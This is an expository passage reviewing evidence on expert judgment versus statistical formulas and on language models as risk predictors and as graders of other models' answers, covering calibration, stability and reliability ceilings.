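Evidence now suggests that doctors predict deaths in intensive care better than scoring systems do. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combines 12 studies in which doctors and scoring systems predicted, within 24 hours of admission, which patients would die. It compares them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of death among patients predicted to die divided by the odds among those predicted to live. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval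 1.19 to 3.08). As with APACHE-II, the doctors may have known things that the scores left out. They may also have influenced the outcome, because a doctor who expects a patient to die can affect how long treatment continues.

The evidence on medical diagnosis is also less favorable to rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that doctors and rules missed similar proportions of diagnoses in 36 of 46 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two. According to the review, these differences probably arose because doctors and rules used different thresholds for diagnosing a disease. Burgess's study had the same difficulty, since changing the formula's threshold changed the kinds of mistakes it made.

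In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies with 92 effect sizes from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the strictest sample, which had 48 effect sizes. For violent or criminal behavior the advantage was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

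*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies of hiring and admissions. Each study had to compare a formula's predictions with experts' holistic judgments of the same outcome, using the same data as far as possible. The experts could have extra information, but the formula could not. The review excluded formulas whose predictors were chosen based on which ones worked in that sample. This left 17 studies with 25 samples of workers or students. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and outcomes.

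| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas did better than experts in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. The experts in the meta-analysis generally knew the jobs and organizations well, so a lack of local knowledge is unlikely to explain their results. The averages in the table use a fairly generous correction for fitting. The strictest correction eliminated the formulas' advantage for two of the outcomes but did not reverse it.

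### Interviews, and the difference between collecting and combining

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. But an interviewer's rating of one quality can be informative even if the interviewer's overall prediction is poor. In many of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected, the formula that beat the experts used interview ratings as one of its inputs. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may give too much weight to a candidate's personality or demeanor when forming an overall view.

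Like Sawyer, Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information better than they combine it. A study in Meehl's book shows this unusually clearly, because the same judges both rated the factors and predicted the outcome. Skilled case readers read clients' initial interviews and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.62 with the clients' later "movement" (roughly, improvement), and 0.52 on 47 new cases. When the judges predicted movement directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

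In Wittman's electroshock study, a formula also did better than the psychiatric staff, and it didn't need an objective set of inputs to do so. Some of its 30 items were highly subjective, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment too, drawing on earlier studies. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the staff.

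The case readers failed when they gave one overall grade, but succeeded when they rated separate features for a formula to combine. This makes the study a close human precedent for having language models grade by rubric, though models may not have the same strengths and weaknesses as the case readers.

### Objections to the comparisons

In some studies, experts lacked information they normally use, especially from personal contact, and defenders of clinical judgment have objected to this. But Sarbin's and Melton's counselors interviewed every student and still did no better than a formula using two numbers. Clinicians had the extra information in most of the other studies too, though intensive care may be an exception.

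Critics also object to crude outcome measures, such as supervisors' ratings or first-year grades. If a measure is merely unreliable, it lowers the correlations for both experts and formulas and usually makes the gap between them look smaller. In an example from Kuncel and colleagues, the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.60, so observed correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 would be 0.32 and 0.39 with a perfectly reliable measure.

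A measure that captures the wrong thing is a more serious problem. Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck studied 500 men released from a Massachusetts reformatory in the early 1920s and reported that 80% had failed. Stevenson and Cox point out that the Gluecks defined failure to include conduct they disapproved of, some of which was not criminal. Under that definition, a psychiatrist who correctly predicted that a man would commit no crimes could have been marked wrong. A formula fitted to it would have predicted the Gluecks' disapproval. Some experts in these studies may have been predicting something more worthwhile than what the researchers measured.

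Another objection is that researchers often tested formulas on the same people they had used to set the weights. Meehl acknowledged this in 1954, but noted that only seven of the multivariable studies had used efficient statistical weights, while eight had set the weights by judgment or some other imperfect method. In eight of the samples collected by Kuncel and colleagues, the formula gave every predictor equal weight, so there were no weights to fit. The formula beat the experts in all eight, by an average of 0.11 in correlation. In the samples that used regression, the average gap was about 0.16. Fitting may therefore explain part of the formulas' advantage, but it can't explain all of it.

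### Structured professional judgment

Since the 1990s, many forensic psychologists have used a compromise called structured professional judgment. A guide such as the HCR-20 for violence lists risk factors supported by research. The evaluator rates whether each factor is present and how relevant it is to this person, then decides on an overall level of risk without a formula or cutoff. With an actuarial instrument such as the Static-99, the evaluator scores similar items but then adds up the points and looks up the total in a table of past reoffending rates.

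Supporters of structured judgment argue that it is as accurate as an actuarial instrument and more useful for deciding what to do. Considerable evidence supports the claim of equal accuracy. According to Palo Alto University's summary, Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found that structured judgment predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, especially when the measure was the evaluator's final rating rather than the sum of the items. In 2011 Singh, Grann and Fazel reached a similar conclusion from 68 studies with 25,980 participants. A 2012 analysis of 73 samples also found no significant difference between the two kinds of instrument, and reported that only 41% of people classed as high risk for violence went on to commit violent offenses, while 91% of low-risk classifications proved correct.

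More recent work supports structured methods in general but does less to settle this dispute. In a review of earlier reviews, Viljoen had warned that the quality of the evidence favoring risk tools over unaided judgment was unclear. Viljoen and Goossens then published a preregistered meta-analysis in 2025 of 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did, even after adjustment for risk of bias. Palo Alto University takes this as support for both actuarial instruments and structured judgment. But the total score from a structured-judgment guide is also a sum, so the finding provides little evidence on whether evaluators should be free to depart from the sum.

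*Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, by Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, reviewed tools that police use to assess risks such as repeated domestic violence. A summary by Ryland (2025) reports that actuarial tools outperformed structured professional judgment across 29 studies and more than 256,000 people. The overall AUC was 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Police officers may have less time and training for such judgments than forensic psychologists, which could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones.

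In both literatures, it is a problem that researchers evaluate their own tools. Palo Alto University cites a 2013 analysis in which studies by a tool's designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. Ryland found a similar bias in the police research. Small differences between competing tools therefore deserve little trust.

Structured professional judgment may do well because the checklist already corrects much of what unaided judges get wrong. Evaluators who have rated the same 20 factors for every person have less room to be inconsistent in their final judgment. If so, most of the benefit comes from considering the same factors each time, and summing the ratings with a formula adds a smaller, less certain gain.

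### How far the findings apply to language models

The experts in these meta-analyses were all human, and some of their errors may have come from fatigue, which does not affect a language model. The studies do not separate fatigue from other causes of error, so they cannot show how much of the gap between experts and formulas would disappear without fatigue.

The finding about training and experience is less encouraging for models. If more expertise did not help people catch up with formulas, a model's wide knowledge may not be enough either. But human experts differ far less from one another than from a language model, so a comparison of novice and senior psychologists is not a safe basis for predicting how a system trained on much of the internet will perform. Models' answers also vary with the wording of a request, which these studies did not measure.

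Both formulas and language models can be biased. Burgess's 21 factors included the nationality of the prisoner's father, and Stevenson and Cox note that Chicago sociologists built race into their prediction tools. Weighting the factors equally did not make them fair. But anyone who read the list could see these factors, remove them and recalculate the scores. A language model may respond to a name or dialect without being told to, and its overall grade contains no separate item for this that someone could remove. If thousands of organizations use the same model, its bias will also affect far more people than one psychiatrist's prejudice could.

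## Experiments on case records: language models against statistical models

Researchers have repeated the old experiments with a language model in place of the psychologist. They give the model and a fitted formula the same case records and use each to estimate the probability of an outcome that is already on file.

Until recently, language models usually lost to statistical models. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks with three measures of accuracy. A language model beat the best traditional method only once, by 0.854 to 0.847. *ClinicalBench* (2024) found much the same with older models. Newer language models have narrowed the gap in ranking patients by risk, and sometimes rank them better than statistical models do, but the probabilities they give are often far off.

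### Same record, same outcome

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, and a statistical model predicted which intensive care patients would die in the hospital after a brain hemorrhage. Both had the same 18 facts about each patient, such as pupil size, coma scores and whether the patient had diabetes. The statistical model used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and the researchers fitted it to 1,016 patients from the same three hospitals as the test patients. Of the 435 test patients, 86 died in the hospital. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.913, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5.3 Instant had an AUC between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on the prompt.

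The language model ranked the patients fairly well, but its probabilities of death were much too high. With the plainest prompt, it classed about 237 of the 435 patients as more likely than not to die, including 154 who lived. It was right in 64% of cases, compared with 88% for XGBoost and 80% for simply predicting that everyone would survive. Adding example cases to the prompt lowered the language model's accuracy to 50%, possibly because all the examples were patients who had died.

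Kuo and colleagues did not formally test calibration, but they looked for the cutoff that best separated deaths from survivals, weighting accuracy in each group equally. For well-calibrated probabilities, this cutoff should be near the base rate, which was 20% here. It was 16% for XGBoost and between 74% and 88% for the language model.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on about 23,000 patients with one of five cancers, from two data sets, MSK-CHORD and Providence. GPT-5.6-Sol read a paragraph of recorded facts about each patient and gave the probability of survival at half-year steps up to ten years. The researchers compared it with random survival forests, which average many decision trees, and fitted a separate forest to each cancer in each data set.

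GPT-5.6-Sol was often close on survival time. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD its average error was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the forest, and for prostate cancer it had the smaller error, 5.52 years against 6.58. But the forest was better at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both data sets. The language model also failed a calibration test in all ten comparisons, while the forest failed in four. (In their discussion, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues describe the language model as well calibrated for two cancers in Providence, which their own table of results contradicts.)

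A further experiment on lung cancer suggests that the language model fell behind because it gained less than the forest from the less important facts. Given only the two most important facts, the stage of the disease and whether it had progressed, each method put about 70% of comparable pairs of MSK-CHORD patients in the right order. With all the facts, the forest improved to 76% and GPT-5.6-Sol to 72%. The forest's lead also grew in Providence, though only from 2 points to 4.

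A language model can catch up with statistical models if researchers train it on outcomes. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of medical measurements taken at irregular times, GPT-5.1 without training on the task scored 7 points below a specialized statistical model on one data set and 47 points below it on another, on a measure that emphasizes rare events. A language model trained on the task averaged 57.4 across five data sets, slightly above the specialized model's 55.5. The last stage of that training, reinforcement learning, cut its average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038. A language model trained this way is close to an actuarial rule, like the RoBERTa trained on chemistry answers.

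### Few labeled cases

Language models with no task-specific training have done best where there was little data to fit a formula. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 18 months of records from Texas Children's Hospital to predict the state of young diabetes patients at 24 months. It covered seven outcomes for type 2 diabetes and four for type 1, with at most 250 test patients for each. Its system, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model cites values from the chart, code checks them, and Cedar averages several of the model's estimates. A single plain request to the same model did about as well as Cedar.

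For type 2 diabetes, Cedar's average AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.700 for ordinary statistical models and 0.656 for those designed for sequences of visits. These averages overstate Cedar's advantage because they include the weaker statistical models. Cedar still beat the best statistical model on nine of the eleven outcomes, but the confidence intervals were clearly separated only for dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats). For that outcome in type 2 diabetes, Cedar's AUC was 0.782 and the best statistical model's was 0.576. Hospitals test blood fats irregularly, and only 675 of the 2,489 patients with type 2 diabetes had the data needed for this outcome.

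The language model and the statistical models did not have quite the same information. Cedar's prompt included two or three sentences of medical guidance for each outcome, which the statistical models could not use. Palacios and colleagues removed the laboratory value that defines each outcome, but they acknowledge that a language model may be able to infer it from related values. They also used standard settings for the statistical models instead of tuning them.

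Cedar's advantage was less consistent on MIMIC-IV, a database of adult hospital patients. The statistical models learned from 2,239 patients, and the test covered another 250. Palacios and colleagues also compared Cedar with published risk scores that doctors already use. Like Cedar, these scores need no fitting to local outcomes. The table gives the difference in AUC, where positive numbers mean Cedar did better.

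| Outcome | Cedar against the best published score | Cedar against the best fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | +0.165 | +0.022 |
| Death in the hospital | +0.133 | −0.073 |
| Readmission within 30 days | +0.030 | −0.041 |

Only 34 of the test patients died in the hospital, so the row for hospital deaths is imprecise, and the language model's lead over the published score for readmission could be due to chance. But the table suggests that a language model may be a good replacement for an old, general-purpose score and a poor one for a formula fitted to a few thousand local cases.

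### Overstated risks

Cedar's probabilities were much worse than its rankings. About 9% of the patients with type 2 diabetes had high blood pressure at 24 months, so predicting the base rate for everyone gave a Brier score of 0.080. Cedar scored 0.436, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. It also did worse than the base rate on the two other harmful outcomes, but better on the four beneficial ones. Palacios and colleagues suggest that when the model classifies a child as high risk, it outputs a high probability without adjusting for how rare the outcome is.

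Other language models have also tended to make pessimistic predictions. GPT-5.3 Instant did so for brain hemorrhage, and GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated long-term survival for nearly all the cancers. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, language models gave higher risk scores than human experts when both applied the HCR-20 to invented offenders. The models' scores also agreed with one another more than the experts' scores did. Because the offenders were invented, there are no real outcomes to show whether the models or the experts were more accurate.

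A fixed formula can correct much of this error. Palacios and colleagues fitted one on past forecasts to shift the stated probabilities toward observed frequencies, a method called recalibration. After recalibration, Cedar's average Brier score for type 2 diabetes improved from 0.234 to 0.151, compared with 0.209 for the base rate, and the model no longer did worse than the base rate on any outcome. But recalibration cannot improve the ranking, and it requires past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce in the settings where language models are most useful.

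Putting past frequencies in the prompt similarly lowered the Brier score, to 0.153. But the language model then predicted more often that patients would stay the same. Of 277 patients whose condition changed between 18 and 24 months, it predicted the change in 51 without the frequencies and in 31 with them.

Meehl's broken-leg argument suggests that a language model should be most useful when a case departs from the usual pattern. In a review of 82 of Cedar's predictions, the model repeated the patient's last known state about as often when that state was going to change (97%) as when it wasn't (88%). A statistical model trained to predict the changes did not do much better than guessing from the previous state, so the records may have lacked the necessary information. There is still little evidence on rare or unusual presentations, where judgment should in theory have its best chance.

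Cedar's written reasoning was little help in spotting its mistakes. Two endocrinologists, both on the research team, read Cedar's cited evidence and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing its probability or the full chart. Cedar had been wrong in 31 of the cases, and in 29 of those at least one doctor reached the same wrong answer. They might have caught more errors with the full chart.

### Reoffending and survey data

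*Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) tested how well seven language models could estimate the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. GPT-5 predicted better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. But only GPT-5 had the transcripts, so its advantage may come more from the information in them than from how well it combines facts. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the test included only 113 cases. GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

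When a language model has only the usual recorded facts, it may add nothing to a statistical model that uses them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a test on defendants whose cases went to different judges. Adding a language model's predictions of reoffending did not improve a regression that already included the recorded variables. This was a weak test, though, because none of those variables predicted reoffending well in that sample.

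According to *Man and machine* (2026), most criminal risk instruments in use still rely on classical actuarial methods and a short list of facts such as age, criminal history and employment. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether a language model would do better with the same list.

The best-known evidence on survey data is from 2024, when researchers used US census records to test language models as risk scores. The models' scores helped distinguish people with different outcomes but were poorly calibrated. The medical studies of 2026 suggest that poor calibration persists, but they can't replace repeating the census tests with current models.

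### Language models as readers for a formula

A language model can also supply only the inputs to a formula that makes the prediction. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A doctor writes a description of the patient, and the language model turns it into named values. Code discards implausible values, and XGBoost computes the risk. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), the language model also creates the inputs by writing yes-or-no questions, which it then answers for each text. Logistic regression sets the weights. Both designs are versions of what Sawyer called trait ratings.

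The cancer study tests this arrangement. In the Providence data, a language model system had extracted facts such as cancer stage and earlier treatment from clinicians' notes. The forest ranked patients better than GPT-5.6-Sol for all five cancers. Both used the same extracted facts, so the difference must come from how each method combined them. GPT-5.6-Sol might have done better with the full notes, which could contain things the extraction left out.

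Text sometimes contains information that the standard variables miss. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports on a regression that predicted reoffending from background facts. When researchers added numerical summaries of residents' messages, produced by an older language model, the AUC for the women's unit rose by 23%. Because the regression had more information than before, this is evidence for using the text, whether a person, a language model or a statistical formula makes the final prediction.

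In the diabetes study, by contrast, using the notes did almost nothing to improve predictions. GPT-5.1 turned social workers' notes into 13 factors, such as food insecurity and unstable housing. Adding these factors changed the average AUC by between −0.02 and +0.01, whether a statistical model or Claude made the prediction. Either the rest of the record already contained the same information, or reducing the notes to 13 simple factors lost what was useful in them.

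Restricting a language model to an additive structure does not necessarily reduce its accuracy much. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (Carlson, 2025) presents a classifier that adds up separate contributions from the parts of a patient's record. On three clinical outcomes, it performed competitively with language models without this restriction. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that simple sums lose little accuracy.

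### Language models as authors of scoring rules

In a third arrangement, the language model helps to write the rule and then plays no part in applying it. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, present a system called AgentScore that produces short medical checklists. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 proposes yes-or-no rules, such as whether a measurement is above some level. It sees descriptions of the variables and summary statistics but no individual records.
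2. Code tests each rule on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or largely duplicate a rule already kept.
3. A second language model step removes rules that make no medical sense.
4. A third step proposes combinations of the remaining rules. Code measures how well each combination predicts, keeps the best one and chooses the cutoff.

Every rule in the finished checklist is worth one point. One checklist, which predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, has four rules and treats two points as high risk. It gives one point if the patient's lung function is at or below 50% of the expected level and another if it is at or below 30%. A patient at 25% gets both points, so this one measurement is enough to classify them as high-risk, even though every rule has equal weight.

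Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore's checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for decision trees, which both had more freedom in how they used the data. An earlier method that builds one-point checklists from a fixed set of variables averaged 0.62. In tests on patients from other institutions, AgentScore's checklists also outperformed established scores for intensive care and guidelines for lung transplants.

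Testing the rules on data made a large difference. When a language model wrote a checklist without that step, the average AUC was only 0.59. This suggests that a fixed rule can sound medically sensible and still predict poorly, though it does not show how well GPT-5 would have predicted the outcomes directly. Dawes's experts could choose the right variables and directions without much help from data, but a model writing bedside rules must also choose exact cutoffs.

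These studies used different patients and outcomes, so comparing their AUCs does not show which of the three arrangements is best. Comparisons within each study are more informative. In these, using past outcomes to determine how to combine the facts usually helped, while giving the language model a formula's output to weigh for itself had less consistent effects. For blood sugar control in type 1 diabetes, Cedar's AUC rose by 0.03 when its prompt included a fitted model's prediction. A regression that combined Cedar's prediction with the fitted model's did about as well. For dyslipidemia, where the fitted model was weak, adding its prediction to the prompt did not improve Cedar's performance.

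A language model could also choose among existing rules. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (2026), a systematic review, recommends using language models this way rather than for direct prediction, because the growing number of published risk models makes it hard for doctors to find one that suits their patients. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing. Choosing a risk model involves choosing a reference class, so a poor choice could undo the benefit of using a formula.

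### Ratings and decisions in disability assessment

Some decisions have no later outcome to predict. For example, official boards in Poland decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care from someone else, which can entitle the family to substantial support. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, put this question to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. The cases were invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia. Each expert judged ten cases, and each model judged 20 cases three times. For each case, the experts and models rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed such care.

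Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between the ratings and the decisions, either among the experts or among the models. They interpret this as inconsistency, since one would expect people with lower functioning to receive support more often. If they are right, asking a person or a language model for a rating first does not ensure that the final decision will follow from it.

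The evidence for this is weak, however. The analysis appears to compare each rater's total number of approvals with that rater's assessments of functioning. Someone could approve support for the cases they rated lowest and still approve no more cases than someone who gave higher ratings. A better test would check, case by case, whether lower ratings led to approval. The samples were also small, so the analysis could have missed a real relationship. And how well a child functions is a different question from whether to approve support, because a child with severe dyslexia may function poorly at school without needing constant care.

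In the study, physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but physicians approved support in an average of 3.7 of their ten cases and psychologists in 5.4. The law refers to "basic life needs". In interviews, most physicians took this to mean bodily needs and self-care, while most psychologists also included emotional and social needs. The language models mostly defined the term as the physicians did and approved an average of 3.6 cases. A written formula could settle this disagreement, because the boards would have to choose one definition and apply it to everyone, but it could not determine which definition is right.

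## Repeat tests: how much a model's grade changes when the answer does not

When a decision has no later outcome, as in the Polish disability cases, researchers can't directly check whether a model's verdict was right, but they can check whether it is stable. They hold the graded answer fixed, change something that should not matter, and see how far the grade moves. They may run the same judge again, reword the instructions, change the scale or use a different judge. If the grade moves, it contains noise, but a stable grade isn't necessarily correct, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly stable.

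### Running the same judge again

In theory, a model with frozen parameters and no random sampling always gives the same input the same grade, so it could count as a mechanical rule. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether this holds for models accessed through a cloud service. Four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, graded the stored answers of ten chatbots ten times, with the model version fixed and random sampling turned off. The chatbots had answered requests from three widely used benchmarks. On Arena-Hard (500 requests) and AlpacaEval 2 (805), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed older model. On MT-Bench (80 two-part requests), it scores each answer from 1 to 10.

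The verdicts still changed between runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, two runs disagreed on average on 4.9% of comparisons. The verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Across judges, the disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

The true rates may be higher. Cloud services sometimes store a response and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again, and Ayyagari did not turn this off. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned an identical stored response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

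Much of the noise disappeared when Ayyagari averaged over hundreds of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same five chatbots at the top in all ten runs, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Depending on the judge and benchmark, two to seven of the nine gaps between chatbots ranked next to each other were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the number of requests was limited. A perfectly stable judge would have resolved at most one more gap.

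Ayyagari also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Most came from companies' product tiers and public leaderboards rather than from published research results. Twelve held in all ten runs of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every judge that graded them. Of the seven failures, three came from judges disagreeing with one another and two from a judge whose verdict changed between runs. In the other two, every judge consistently ranked the chatbot expected to lose higher, so the expectation may have been wrong.

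### Changing the wording or the scale

Rewording the instructions changes more verdicts than repeating them unchanged. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate". They also repeated the instructions unchanged to measure how often each judge agreed with itself. The table shows how many percentage points lower agreement was after rewording than after an unchanged repeat.

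| What the judge decides | Possible answers | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |

The five-point scale explains much of the difference. Most changes on the full scale were of only one point, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. This favors rubrics of yes-or-no questions, at least for stability, although merging levels throws away information.

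Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgment, so some of the lost agreement may reflect real differences between them. Judges from the same company also tend to behave alike. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they consider important.

The software around a judge can also affect how consistent its ratings are. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most stable judge in Ayyagari's tests, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeated requests when Bellibatlu and colleagues queried it directly. When it rated the summaries in batches of fifty inside an agent program, the figure fell to 68.4%.

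In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on the grading scale but kept the description of each level, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should reverse its numbers and leave the grade unchanged. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and in 30 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than 2 points compared with a plain repeat.

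A judge can be very consistent on a plain repeat and still be sensitive to the numbering. When Kim and colleagues reran Gemma-4-31B on a set of news summaries, it gave the same score 97.7% of the time, the highest rate of the seven judges. When they reversed the numbering, it agreed with its original score only 80.8% of the time, a loss of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 started lower, at 86.2%, but lost only about 4 points. A test that only reran the two judges would have made Gemma look more dependable.

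### Changing the judge

Switching to another judge model usually changes the grade more than changing the instructions does. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari's judges gave the same answers average scores ranging from 7.6 to 9.6 out of 10. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above the chatbot Qwen3-235B. It may favor its own answers, but Ayyagari's length limit cut some answers short, and the judges may have differed in how they graded those.

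In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten models as judges, each with several sets of instructions. Given the correct answers, the judges marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and neither longer instructions nor more reasoning before the verdict changed this much. But the kinds of mistakes they made varied with the instructions and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest instructions and 52.4% with the longest, and switching the model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

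These figures describe a small number of errors. A judge that is 96.5% accurate makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If its leniency is 81%, it passes 17 wrong answers and fails 4 right ones, which raises the measured score by 13 answers, or about 2 percentage points. At the same accuracy, a change of 56 points in leniency moves the measured score by about 4 percentage points. That would hardly affect a comparison between a strong system and a weak one, but it could reverse the order of two similar systems graded by different judges.

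The judges' accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because the labels came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed on an answer, their verdict counted as correct. People labeled the remaining 47 cases, on which two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

The same judges also rated how positive or toxic sentences were. Their average ratings were usually close to people's, with a typical gap of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, where the judges' toxicity ratings were too high, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the middle of the range.

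### The reliability ceiling

Grading more answers removes only some of a judge's noise. If one judge scores a particular chatbot higher than other judges do, perhaps because of the chatbot's style, grading more answers will measure this tendency more precisely but won't reduce it.

Anand works out how much this limits a benchmark's reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in systems' scores that comes from differences on which judges in general would agree. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability can't exceed

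S / (S + J),

where S is the variance of those agreed differences and J is the variance of individual judges' tendencies to favor or disfavor particular systems. If S is 3 and J is 2, the ceiling is 3/5, or 0.60. A second judge halves J, which raises the ceiling to 3/4, or 0.75. No number of extra questions could do that with the first judge alone.

To estimate these ceilings, Anand had nine judges give scores from 0 to 5 to answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Researchers often look for a reliability of at least 0.8.

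| Questions from | Ceiling for one of all nine judges | Ceiling for one of six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The last column better reflects current practice, because the other three judges were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. One good judge can therefore be enough on some benchmarks. Better instructions also help: on the same MT-Bench questions, replacing Anand's generic instructions with the benchmark's own, which include a wider scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80.

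Asking which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, almost removing it. Judges who disagree about how many points an answer deserves may still agree that it is better than another. This experiment was much smaller, with 12 systems, 4 judges and 24 questions, but even the low end of its uncertainty range, 0.934, was above every ceiling for single scores in the table.

Comparisons introduce a different bias, however. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not help, so Anand ran every comparison in both orders.

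Many published improvements are smaller than these methods can detect. In 17 papers that Anand found, the median improvement on MT-Bench was 0.17 points after conversion to a scale of 0 to 5. With one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions, Anand's method could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.54 points, and all 17 improvements were smaller. Of 53 published improvements in win rates, 37 were also too small to detect. The improvements may still be real, and Anand's thresholds come from that study's own judges and instructions, but a single benchmark score is weak evidence for gains of this size.

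### Noise in human grades and in the answers themselves

Model judges look better when compared with people. Anand used summaries from 16 systems that three experts and five crowd workers had all rated. For each group of raters, Anand divided the variance from raters favoring different systems by the variance from differences between systems that the raters agreed on. This ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Anand concludes that the models are more self-consistent than human experts.

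The comparison covers only one quality in one older data set, and it measures agreement between raters. Model judges could agree closely because they make the same mistakes. On the same summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

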